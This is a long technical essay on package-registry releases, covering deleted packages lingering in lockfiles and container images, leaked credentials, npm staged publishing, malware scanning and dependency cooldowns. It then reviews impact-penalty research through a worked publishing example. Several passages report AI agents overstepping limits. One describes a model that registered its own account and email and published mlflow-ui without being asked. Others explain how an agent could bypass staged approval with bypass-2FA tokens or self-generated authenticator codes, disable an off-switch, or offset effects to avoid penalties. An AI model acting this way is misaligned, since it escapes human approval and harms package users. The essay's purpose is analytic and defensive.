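Some projects keep installing a deleted release without anyone intending it. The lockfile of uv, a Python installer, stores the direct address of each file, so uv doesn't need to consult the index. CERT.at tested this with a harmless package on PyPI's trial site. After the package was removed, uv still installed it from the lockfile, but three other Python tools did not.

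People still downloaded the last legitimate release of umap more than 1,000 times after January 1, 2026, about two months after its owner had removed it. Most of the downloads came from uv. The leftover file kept old projects working and kept them away from the new owner's version, but a malicious release that remained available in the same way would keep infecting new machines. CERT.at found few downloads of the other removed packages it checked and suspects that the problem is small.

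A registry that withdraws a package also has no control over container images that already include it. An image bundles a program with everything it needs, and build systems and servers download it whole. When attackers published a malicious LiteLLM release on October 21, 2026, in an attack separate from the one in March, the project's release pipeline sent it to PyPI and to two public services for container images. PyPI quarantined its copy in under two hours, according to GitGuardian (2026), a company that searches for leaked credentials, but the quarantine did not affect the images.

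Images can also hide secrets for a long time. In *Incident Report: Leaked GitHub Personal Access Token* (2024), PyPI administrator Ee Durbin described how a key to Durbin's own GitHub account ended up in a public image in March 2023. The key gave administrator access to the code of PyPI and of Python itself. Durbin cancelled it as soon as someone reported it in June 2024, almost 16 months later. A review found no sign that anyone had misused it.

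### Private material published by accident

A release can cause harm without an attack. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code in an npm release. This let outsiders read, keep and share code that the company had meant to keep private, though installing the release did not harm anyone's machine.

If npm's mirrors still work as the company described in 2020, thousands of other registries could have had a copy within seconds of the upload. Withdrawing the release would stop npm from distributing more copies but would not remove the existing ones.

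npm's advice to people who publish private data is to treat it as "irreversibly public" and change whatever secrets they can. This works for a password, because a stolen copy becomes worthless once the owner replaces it. Source code has no equivalent. A company can rewrite its program, but readers still know how the old version worked.

People sometimes delete a file that exposes a password but forget to replace the password. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a similar mistake. On May 27, someone on the team accidentally put a file containing an administrator's key in a public code repository. The team noticed and deleted the file about three hours later but did not cancel the key. An attacker used it on October 10 and eventually gained enough access to publish the malicious release. Cancelling the key in May would have blocked this route, but deleting the file may have made the problem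 look solved.

### Credentials and malware on users' machines

After the March attack, PyPI worked with the maintainers of LiteLLM and telnyx to remove the bad releases and replace the maintainers' publishing tokens (PyPI, 2026). People who had installed those releases had to replace their own tokens.

In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock published an analysis of the data stolen through LiteLLM in March. According to GitGuardian, Hudson Rock traced records from 118,829 build-machine runs to 2,488 company domains. Many other records contained database passwords and cloud credentials but no company name or email address. Nobody can warn the owners of those credentials, who may not know to replace them.

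Leaked credentials can stay valid even while publicly visible. GitGuardian reported a set of PyPI publishing tokens it had found in public code, and PyPI's records showed that 62 still worked. Those 62 belonged to users with rights over 125 live projects, which a worm that found the tokens might have been able to infect.

Malware can also remain after the user uninstalls the package that brought it. The October LiteLLM malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for projects that never used LiteLLM. GitGuardian warns that the malware's startup files could persist outside the package. It advises users to rebuild affected systems from trusted copies, then use a clean machine to cancel exposed credentials. If users replaced the credentials first, malware that was still running could steal the new credentials too.

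### Which harms can be undone

| Harm | Recoverable? | By whom | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry keeps serving a bad release | Yes | The maintainer, if the rules allow it; otherwise the registry's staff | Little work, but projects that need the release may break |
| A version number is used up | No | Nobody | Almost none: the corrected release takes the next number |
| A deletion breaks other people's builds | Often | The maintainer or registry staff, or each affected project | Manual restoration, or changes to every project that used the missing release |
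| Mirrors keep copies | Partly | Each mirror's operator | Someone has to find the copies and notify every operator |
| Lockfiles and container images include the release | Yes, one at a time | Each project's owner | An update and a rebuild, once the owner knows |
| Malware remains on a machine | Usually | The machine's owner | Rebuilding the system from trusted copies |
| A thief holds working credentials | Future access, yes; past use, no | Whoever controls each credential | Replacing every credential the machine could reach |
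| A faulty release corrupts a user's files | Only with a backup | The user | Restoring the files and losing any work since the backup |
| Private data or source code becomes public | No | Nobody | A permanent loss of secrecy |

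## Holding releases back before people can install them

A maintainer can easily discard a release that nobody can install yet and upload a corrected one, because no machine has run its code, no mirror has copied it and no lockfile lists it. A delay between upload and installation therefore makes publishing reversible for as long as the delay lasts. But unless somebody uses that time to find out what is wrong, people will install the same bad release a little later.

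PyPI makes a file installable as soon as the upload finishes. npm used to work much the same way, but in 2026 it introduced an automatic malware scan and an optional queue in which a person approves each release. Many installers also offer a cooldown, which makes them ignore releases younger than a set age.

### Staged publishing on npm

Suppose the maintainer of cosmiconfig wants a person to approve version 8.4.0 before it goes live. The project's build system runs `npm stage publish` instead of the usual publishing command, and npm puts the archive in a queue. According to npm's documentation, this step doesn't need a second authentication factor. A maintainer can then download the archive, inspect it, and approve or reject it. npm serves the release only after a maintainer approves it using a second factor. If the maintainer rejects it, npm removes it from the queue.

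npm opened staged publishing to all projects in May 2026, but each project has to choose it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends combining it with trusted publishing. A maintainer can limit the trusted workflow to staging, and npm then refuses any release that the workflow tries to publish directly.

This arrangement protects everyone who installs the package, whatever tools and settings they use. It can stop releases the maintainer never intended, such as the one ChainDrop's attacker published through keyv's own release automation. It can also prevent accidents that removing a release later wouldn't fix. If the npm release that exposed Claude Code's source code had gone into a queue first, Anthropic could have noticed the extra files and rejected the release before the source code became public.

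Someone still has to review held releases before approving them. npm's website lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with a single second-factor check. That suits projects that release dozens of packages together, but a person who approves 100 releases at once probably reads few of them.

An agent that works for a maintainer can add releases to the queue on its own but can't approve them. If the package is new, npm immediately publishes a placeholder under its name, so the agent can also claim a name without anyone's approval. An agent with a token that skips the second factor can bypass the queue and publish directly until a change GitHub plans for early 2027. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), such tokens already can't change a package's maintainers or its trusted publishing settings, so an agent couldn't use one to remove a staging-only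 limit.

Staging offers much less protection against an agent with its own account. The model that uploaded mlflow-ui to PyPI had registered the account itself, and on npm it would have received the approval request itself. npm accepts codes from an authenticator app as a second factor, according to Nesbitt's *two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), and ordinary software can generate those codes. Staging depends on a human holding the second factor but does not check that one does.

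### Scanning before a release goes live

In July 2026, npm began scanning new releases for malware before anyone could install them. The scan typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, but can take 15 or more at busy times or for large packages. npm then publishes the release, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The publisher may be able to appeal a block. Legitimate packages that resemble malware, such as security tools, must include a description of what they do.

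The scan covers all npm users without anyone having to switch it on. Five minutes may also be enough to catch some serious attacks, since Socket's scanner flagged the malicious axios dependency six and a half minutes after its upload. But a malware scanner won't necessarily flag an accidental bug, so an agent can still publish a broken release on its own, only a few minutes later than before.

The publisher can't use those minutes to correct a mistake, because npm's commands for deprecating and unpublishing a release don't work until the scan is over. An agent that notices an error 30 seconds after uploading has to wait for the release to go live before it can try to withdraw it. A cancel command would let the publisher withdraw the release during the scan.

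On September 7, 2026, the scan missed malware that it should have recognised (the date comes from ThreatCluster's *Itpro Shai-Hulud npm Payload Resurfaces After 111 Days Dormancy*). *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four packages uploaded within an hour carried a version of the Shai-Hulud worm from May, when a compromised account had published 639 malicious versions of the @antv packages. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido found that the old and new files had the same checksum, so a program could have spotted the copy without analysing the code.

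Corgea, a security company, concluded that defenders should expect slightly altered copies to get through as well. That seems right, because an altered copy is harder to recognise than an exact one. But four packages aren't enough to work out how often the scan fails. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* counts more than 6,500 advisories about npm malware in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many malicious uploads the scan has blocked since July.

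### Cooldowns in installers

A cooldown makes an installer ignore recent releases. With a three-day cooldown, an installer running on Thursday skips everything uploaded since Monday and takes the newest remaining release that fits the project's version range. If the registry withdraws a bad release within three days of its upload, the installer never picks it.

Cooldowns protect only the people who use them. An agent with publishing rights can still make a release public immediately, and anyone without a cooldown can install it. Anyone can also read and copy the files, so a cooldown would not have kept Claude Code's source code private.

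The delays in force in late 2026 vary a good deal:

| Where | Delay | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| npm's registry, malware scan | About 5 minutes, sometimes 15 or more | Yes |
| npm's registry, staged publishing | Until a maintainer approves | No |
| PyPI | None | Not applicable |
| Dependabot | 3 days, except for security updates | Yes |
| pnpm 11 | 1 day | Yes, but not strictly |
| The npm, pip and uv installers | Whatever the user sets | No |

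Dependabot's default cooldown took effect on July 14, 2026 (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). npm's installer has no equivalent default. GitHub's list of new security defaults for npm 12, published that month, did not include a minimum release age.

pnpm's default is looser than it sounds. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, introduced the one-day wait but left its strict mode off. According to the release notes for *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, if the installer still settles on a release less than a day old, it adds that release to the project's list of exemptions and carries on. A new package has no older release to choose instead, so this default probably wouldn't keep out an npm equivalent of mlflow-ui.

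Even a loose delay can interrupt ordinary work. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes an automated build that stopped because a lockfile listed a caniuse-lite release that was about four and a half hours old. The project depended on caniuse-lite only indirectly, and the package has a new release almost every day.

Cooldowns also handle corrections badly. Suppose an agent publishes a broken cosmiconfig 8.4.0 on Monday and a repaired 8.4.1 on Tuesday. On Thursday evening, 8.4.0 is old enough for an installer with a three-day cooldown and 8.4.1 is not, so the installer uses the broken version. The agent's operator can prevent this only by withdrawing 8.4.0 as well, which npm may not allow if other packages depend on cosmiconfig. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, avoids part of the problem by lifting the cooldown when a project's current version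 of a package has been retired.

An attacker might try to get around an age limit by adding a malicious file to an old release. PyPI lets publishers add files to an existing release because they often prepare separate files for different operating systems, and a tool that checked only the release's age would accept the new file. PyPI has narrowed this gap by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to LWN's *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*.

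### Would a delay have stopped past attacks?

William Woodruff, a co-author of the withdrawn proposal to limit deletion on PyPI, made the best-known case for waiting to install new releases in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). Woodruff looked at ten past attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have protected anyone who used it from those eight. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, which went undetected for about five weeks.

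GitHub reviewed 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 before choosing a three-day delay for Dependabot, and found that most of the bad releases had disappeared within hours. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) argues that even a 12-hour delay would have blocked the attacks on axios and Nx entirely. For Nx the margin was only 12 minutes, because npm left two of the less popular packages up for 11 hours and 48 minutes. Datadog calls 12 hours an aggressive lower bound and notes that people commonly recommend a week.

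Like all figures for exposure time, these comparisons leave out undiscovered attacks. They also assume that attackers and their victims would have behaved the same way if most people had waited. Woodruff's sample was small, as he acknowledged, and he and GitHub both chose prominent cases. There is good evidence that a cooldown of a few days would have protected an individual user from the best-known attacks of recent years, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone used one.

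### How many projects wait

Few projects chose a waiting period for updates before GitHub made one the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 1,462 repositories that actively used Dependabot among the 10,000 most popular on GitHub. Of these, 135 (9.2%) adopted its cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026.

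No project that adopted a cooldown had given it up entirely by the end of the study, and three that removed it while investigating a fault later put it back. Seven days was the most common general delay, used in 64.3% of the configurations that set one. All six recorded increases were from three or four days to seven. Many projects added the cooldown because a security checker had warned that it was missing, and zizmor, a common checker, asks for seven days by default. The popularity of seven days therefore doesn't show that it is the best choice.

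The projects that waited also tended to have more contributors, with a median of 360 against 179 for the others, and more of them had published a security policy (55% against 34%). If that pattern extends beyond popular projects, the people who still install new releases immediately are disproportionately those least able to deal with an infection. Dependabot's new default may have reduced the difference, since small projects now get a three-day wait automatically.

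Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. This doesn't mean that half of all installs happen that soon, but a single malicious release is enough to compromise an organisation.

### Staging at PyPI and elsewhere

In August 2026, Nesbitt surveyed 25 package registries and described only npm as having a working queue that holds releases for human approval. Packagist, the main registry for PHP, plans a similar step in which a maintainer would confirm each release with a security key. Some other registries have had human checks for years. Staff at CRAN, which serves the statistical language R, review every package, and Homebrew accepts new versions as pull requests.

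*PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022), one of two proposals under discussion for PyPI, would let a publisher upload a release, test it privately, and then publish all its files at once. It is still a draft. The staging is a convenience for the publisher, and anyone with permission to upload to the project may also publish the staged release, so an agent with upload rights could complete both steps alone.

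The second proposal, posted on Python's discussion forum in June 2026 under the title *Pre-Pep*, would have PyPI hide each new release while scanners examine it. Its author expected this to take five to ten minutes. If the scanners returned no results by a deadline, PyPI would publish the release anyway.

A participant who runs a malware scanner for PyPI doubted that a 30-minute hold would be long enough. It would stop some repeated abuses that PyPI already removes within three to ten minutes, but stopping most malware would take a hold of hours, preferably a full day, because the scanner raises so many false alarms. It produces about 200 alerts a day, and after checking them by hand the participant reports only five to ten packages. If PyPI blocked everything the scanner flagged, at least 95% of the blocked releases would be ones the participant wouldn't have reported.

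Other participants worried about a delay because programmers are used to installing a release as soon as they upload it. One participant recalled having to switch off part of pip's caching because even a short lag had confused people. Several preferred to let maintainers require manual approval on PyPI's own website. That would keep a release from going live even if someone had taken over the project's GitHub account, or if an agent had permission to trigger its release workflow.

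### Do people who wait rely on others to be hit first?

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns use other people as unpaid testers. Users without one get hacked, people notice, and the registry withdraws the release before users with a cooldown would have installed it. Paterson also considers the protection unreliable, because a single `pip install` outside the project's settings can bypass it.

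Paterson would put the delay at the registry instead. New releases would wait in an upload queue for some days while scanners and volunteers could examine them and the public could see what had changed. Every user would get the same protection without configuring anything. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. Registries could fund the queue by charging companies for a faster review.

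Defenders of cooldowns reply that security scanners, not victims, find most malware. In a Lobsters forum thread, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, one commenter argues that the wait is useful even if nobody installs the release in the meantime, and asks readers to imagine a registry where only scanners could see a new release until they had cleared it. In another Lobsters thread, about Paterson's essay, a commenter compares cooldowns to the gradual rollouts that many apps use, except that users choose how early to update.

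The disagreement depends largely on how T, the exposure time, responds when more people wait. If c is the share of unpinned installs with a cooldown longer than T, the installs formula becomes:

installs ≈ r × u × (1 − c) × T

Suppose half of those who downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026 had waited instead (c = 0.5). If scanners detect the malware, T stays the same and the total falls by half, from 119,000 downloads to about 60,000. If detection depends on a certain number of people being affected first, the first report takes twice as long, 158 minutes instead of 79. PyPI still takes about 72 minutes to respond, so the total is about 90,000.

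In that second case, cooldowns still reduce total downloads, but the half who didn't wait account for all 90,000 of them, compared with about 60,000 if nobody had waited. When detection depends on victims, Paterson is therefore right that people who wait make things worse for those who don't.

Both scanning companies and users detect malware. Scanning companies quickly found the attacks on axios and TanStack, but users reported the one on LiteLLM and raised the first alarm about Nx. PyPI's figures for part of 2024 show somewhat more reports through the public button than through the researchers' channel, though researchers can use the button too. The defenders' claim fits new packages with few users better than popular ones.

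Paterson's queue would also have to rely on scanners, because only volunteers would install a release while it was queued. A participant in the *Pre-Pep* discussion asked who would spot a malicious release if everyone were waiting, and that question applies at least as strongly to a queue. If scanners are good enough to make a queue work, people with cooldowns depend much less on victims than Paterson suggests. If they aren't, most malware would leave the queue undetected and reach everyone at once.

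With a queue, the registry can tell every maintainer that a release is waiting, and a maintainer who didn't make it will know at once that something is wrong. This doesn't depend on scanners or on someone being harmed first. The same notice could alert an operator whose agent had published without being asked, as long as the agent was using the operator's account. For mlflow-ui, however, the notice would have gone to an email address that the model had set up itself.

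The objection that people with a cooldown free-ride on early installers is strongest for the honest mistakes that agents are likely to make. Malware scanners don't test whether a date parser returns the right date, so people who install the release early will usually be the first to find such a bug. A human approver with a good set of tests could find it before anyone installs the release, which is a reason to prefer staging for releases by agents.

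### Attackers who wait and fixes that arrive late

Datadog expects patient attackers to adapt to cooldowns by keeping their malware inactive until the waiting period is over. Malware that does nothing at first takes longer to discover, and GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor. If many attackers do this, estimates based on the short exposure times of past attacks will overstate how much a cooldown protects people.

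A waiting period does make attacks harder, however. Scanners can examine code before anyone runs it, and a longer wait gives them more time to do so. The owner of a stolen account also has a week to notice an unfamiliar release. Delays hinder worms more than other malware, because each new round of infections has to wait for the next victims' cooldowns to end, and people can revoke the stolen tokens in the meantime. None of this helps much against an attacker who has patiently earned a maintainer's trust, as happened with xz, because nobody on the project has reason to suspect the release.

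The other objection is that cooldowns delay security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in cosmiconfig 8.3, a project that waits a week to install the fix in version 8.4 remains open to attack for that week. Most tools handle this with exemptions. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, whatever the cooldown. pnpm has a command that looks for dependencies with known flaws, and Kochan explains that its repair option exempts the first fixed version of each from the wait. Projects can also exempt packages by name. Tanaka and colleagues found only five projects that did, in some cases to get fixes to security-critical libraries, such as those for cryptography, quickly.

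These automatic exemptions depend on a published security advisory. If a maintainer, or an agent acting for one, releases a fix without reporting the flaw, the tools hold it back like any other new version. An attacker who controlled a package could also exploit the exemption by reporting an invented flaw in the previous version and presenting a malicious release as the fix. Whoever checks the advisory might detect the deception, but the apparent emergency would put them under pressure to decide quickly.

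## Penalising side effects and irreversible steps: what the formal methods say about publishing

Queues and cooldowns act on a release after an agent has decided to upload it. Researchers have also tried to change the decision itself, by training agents to prefer actions that disturb less of the world. This work comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises its total reward. If the designer rewards an agent only for getting a bug fix published, harm to the people who install it does not reduce the agent's reward.

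An impact penalty is meant to cover such omissions without a list of everything the agent must not break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, and s′ is the baseline state it is compared with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalised. Their examples are an agent that breaks a vase standing in its shortest path and an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the little time saved by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

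### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a tiny simulated world of squares, laid out as a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent only had to walk to a goal square. With this baseline, two of the three deviation measures they tried led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. Other people constantly make irreversible changes to a registry, so an agent penalised for every departure from the starting state would have a reason to obstruct their releases.

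An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the dish either way, so the agent is not penalised for it. But this baseline can cause offsetting, in which an agent cancels effects that it should leave alone. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent was penalised at every later step that the vase stayed intact. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to avoid this penalty.

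*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The penalty for an action applies once, when the agent takes it, and the agent gains nothing by cancelling the effect later.

However, comparing the two states immediately after the action misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues address this with rollouts, simulating the agent doing nothing further from both the state after the action and the baseline, then comparing the two futures. Publishing needs the same treatment because an upload has not yet affected anyone at the moment it happens.

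### Relative reachability

Earlier work often measured deviation by whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. That measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible step, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how much of the world the agent has put out of its own reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

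The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from s to x. A discounted version also multiplies by a factor slightly below 1 for each step taken. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. In one gridworld, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner where the agent could never retrieve it. Relative reachability made the agent take a slightly longer route, while the older measure failed with every baseline. With relative reachability and the stepwise baseline, the agent also left the sushi alone and kept the vase off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding such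 failures a bare minimum, and say the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds because it needs the reachability of every state from every other.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues start from the expectation that designers will misstate the reward and want to correct it later. A correction is useless if the agent has already broken something that the corrected task requires. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

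PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on acted as well as possible for that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the result doesn't depend on the units in which the designer scores the auxiliary goals.

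Surprisingly, the goals can be arbitrary. In the experiments, each was a set of random numbers attached to the states of a gridworld. The default was 30 goals, but as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The full method, with rollouts, reached the best outcome in all five gridworlds. An ordinary learner failed in three, and the original version of relative reachability, which uses the inaction baseline, failed in two.

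One of the five worlds contained an off-switch that the agent could disable. Disabling it gives the agent more options, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage the agent from doing so. Turner and colleagues therefore use the absolute difference in their formula, which penalises gains as well.

A simpler version of AUP, which looked only one step ahead, also failed the off-switch test because Qᵢ assumes that the agent pursues goal i perfectly from the next step onwards. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now appears to change very little.

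### Counting other people's options

Under both of these penalties, breaking a vase matters because the agent can no longer reach a world where the vase is intact. Neither formula includes the vase's owner. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of AUP, that it protects the agent's own future options.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replaced the agent's abilities with other people's prospects. During the task, their agent receives the ordinary reward r multiplied by α₁. At its final step, it receives

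α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s_end)

The value function V gives the total reward that someone else can expect to collect starting from s_end, the state in which the agent leaves the world. The agent needs a list of possible value functions, with a probability P(V) for each, but doesn't need to know whose they are. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and everyone else's expected rewards matter, respectively.

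In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory with a single key. With α₂ near zero, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the other was locked out and scored −123. With α₂ between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent put the key back on its way out, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other agent's by 90.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might avoid finishing its task so that it isn't penalised for the state it leaves behind. They also offer no way to obtain a realistic list of value functions, which is a serious gap for an agent whose actions affect strangers.

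### Learning from experience what can be undone

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate reversibility without working out which states the agent can reach. They define the degree of reversibility φ(s, a) as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to state s after taking action a there. Computing φ is usually hard, so they instead train a neural network on the easier task of predicting which of two shuffled observations from the same past run came first. If one kind of state always comes after another, the step between them is probably irreversible.

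Let ψ(x, y) be the probability that y comes after x in runs that contain both. The estimated reversibility of an action is then

φ̄(s, a) = average of ψ(s_next, s)

over the states s_next to which the action may lead. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that φ̄ is at least half of φ_π, the probability of returning to s under the policy π that produced the data. An estimate near zero therefore shows that the agent, behaving as it did in the data, would rarely get back. The theorem does not work in the other direction, so a high estimate doesn't prove that an action is reversible.

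An agent can use the estimate as a penalty, or as a filter that rejects any action whose estimate falls below a chosen threshold. In a gridworld where walking on grass spoiled it, an agent with a filter set at 0.2 learned to reach its goal and never stepped on the grass during training. In another test, filtering random actions produced a policy that balanced a pole seemingly indefinitely, in runs capped at 50,000 steps. Two standard learning methods balanced it for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In both tests, the agent's observations included whatever it could damage.

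### One faulty release under all four methods

This example uses invented numbers, and nobody has run it as an experiment. An agent has prepared a release with a bug that wipes a user's saved work. It can publish the release, stage it for a maintainer's approval, or do nothing. Publishing earns a task reward of 1, staging earns 0.9 because it is slower, and doing nothing earns 0.

Once the release is live, ten users install it automatically, one at each step, and lose their work. The agent has just enough time to withdraw it before the first install. If the agent stages the release, the maintainer notices the bug and rejects the release in 80% of cases, and otherwise approves it.

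Suppose first that relative reachability covers only the states the agent's sandbox shows, in which the release is absent, queued or live. The agent can publish, withdraw and stage again as often as it likes, so it can reach all three states from any of them. Publishing and staging therefore both get a penalty of 0. Discounting hardly helps, because if each move takes one step and the discount factor is 0.99, both penalties are still only about 0.003.

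AUP can fail even if the designer has thought of the users. An agent might have three auxiliary goals worth up to 10 points each: passing tests, a tidy working folder, and one point for every user whose work is intact. Publishing doesn't affect the tests or the folder. For the users, a one-step comparison measures how well the agent could protect their work if it pursued only that goal from the next step. It could withdraw the release before anyone installed it and score the full 10, the same as if it had done nothing, so the penalty is again 0. In reality the agent has no reason to withdraw the release and moves on to its next task.

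The considerate agent's result depends on whose value functions the designer lists. If the list covers only the project's own developers, who build from source and never install the release, nobody on it loses anything and publishing looks harmless.

Learned reversibility fails because the logs don't record who installed a package while it was live. Suppose the logs come from trial runs in which an agent publishes a test package and then removes it, so each run is logged as "absent, live, absent". The package is absent once before it is live and once after, so the reversibility estimate for publishing is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter lets the agent publish. The estimate is correct for the registry's listing, which did return to its earlier state, but it doesn't account for the people who installed the package in the meantime.

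### Longer rollouts and a model of the installers

Including the installers in the state and following them for long enough fixes these failures. For relative reachability, suppose the state also records how many users have lost their work, from 0 to 10, which makes 3 × 11 = 33 states. Immediately after publishing, the agent can reach all 33 because it can still withdraw the release in time, so a one-step comparison still gives a penalty of 0. After a rollout of ten further steps without action, everyone has lost their work and the agent can reach only three states, so the penalty is 30/33, or 0.91. The penalty for staging is a fifth of that, 0.18.

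With those penalties, staging is the best choice for any β between about 0.14 and 5. The agent publishes below that range and does nothing above it.

The same changes also fix the other methods. Under AUP with a ten-step rollout, publishing reduces the third goal from 10 points to 0, out of a total of 30. For the considerate agent, given the ten users' own value functions at one point each, publishing removes all of the users' average value and staging removes a fifth of it. If the logs record users' work, no run returns to the original state after a harmful publication, so the estimate for publishing falls to 0. The estimate for staging stays at 0.4 because runs do return to that state when the maintainer rejects a staged release.

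| Quantity | Publish, before repair | Stage, before repair | Publish, after repair | Stage, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| AUP penalty, divided by SCALE | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Loss of other people's average value | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Learned reversibility (low means irreversible) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

At the default λ of 0.67 from Turner and colleagues' experiments, AUP now scores publishing at 0.78 and staging at 0.86, so the agent stages. But if the designer lists thirty equally large goals and only one concerns the users, the penalty for publishing shrinks to 0.03 and the agent publishes again. Adding goals to make an agent more careful can therefore make it less careful.

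### What the repairs cost

A model of installers grows quickly as users are added. Recording each of the ten users separately, instead of counting them, gives 3,072 states and more than nine million pairs of states to check for reachability. The LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had 119,000 downloads, so a practical version would have to use a few summary figures, such as the expected number of installs from the formula r × u × T. Those figures would estimate how many machines a release might reach but not what its users would lose.

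Counting users also makes relative reachability a poor measure of how many people are harmed. If all N users of a package lose their work, the same calculation gives a penalty of N/(N + 1), which is 0.91 for ten users and almost exactly 1 for a million. The designer could fix this by putting all packages into one model, but that model would be vastly larger.

The length of the rollout is also hard to choose. A few hours would cover most installs of a popular package before the registry withdrew it, but would miss a thief who uses stolen passwords months later. Longer simulations take more computation and are less accurate, because they have to predict what users, maintainers and registry staff will do.

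Rollouts also usually assume that the agent does nothing after the action under evaluation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent may then evaluate a jump without planning the landing. Similarly, if an agent publishes a library as two matching packages, the rollout would assume it stops after the first upload, leaving users with half an update. Using the agent's actual plan would solve this, but a plan that includes "withdraw the release if anything goes wrong" may make publishing look safer than it is.

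Methods that learn reversibility from logs are hard to apply to publishing because suitable logs are hard to collect safely. A test registry is the safest place for an agent to practise, but strangers don't install packages from it, so an agent trained on its logs may learn that publishing does no lasting harm. Logs of real releases would include installs by strangers, but collecting them would sometimes involve real losses for those users.

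Logs of ordinary project history also mislead because maintainers leave nearly all their releases up, so "live" almost always comes after "absent" rather than before it. The estimate would correctly mark publishing as hard to reverse, but it would do the same for adding a file that nobody happened to delete. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies related weaknesses in the method. The method judges only pairs of events within a fixed time window, so it can miss slow reversals, and it applies a single threshold to very different actions. Restoring lost work from a backup a month later, for example, would probably fall outside the window.

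### Offsetting after a release

Suppose now that the release fixes a bug, all ten users want it, and the task reward is still 1. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalised at every step for the difference between this world and one in which it never published. If the state records how many users have updated, and the agent can't return their machines to the old version, relative reachability gives a penalty of k/11 once k users have the fix. With β at 0.2, the total penalty for leaving the release up for twenty steps is about 2.8. There is no penalty if the agent withdraws it before the first install. The agent therefore scores highest by publishing the fix, collecting the reward and removing the release before anyone can use it.

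Withdrawing the release would be pointless, and harmful if other packages had already started to depend on it, because removing it could break their builds. But the agent should withdraw a faulty release. Lindner and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether the effect is a consequence of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, or only a by-product of the steps taken to complete it. They conclude that no existing baseline prevents harmful offsetting while allowing useful offsetting.

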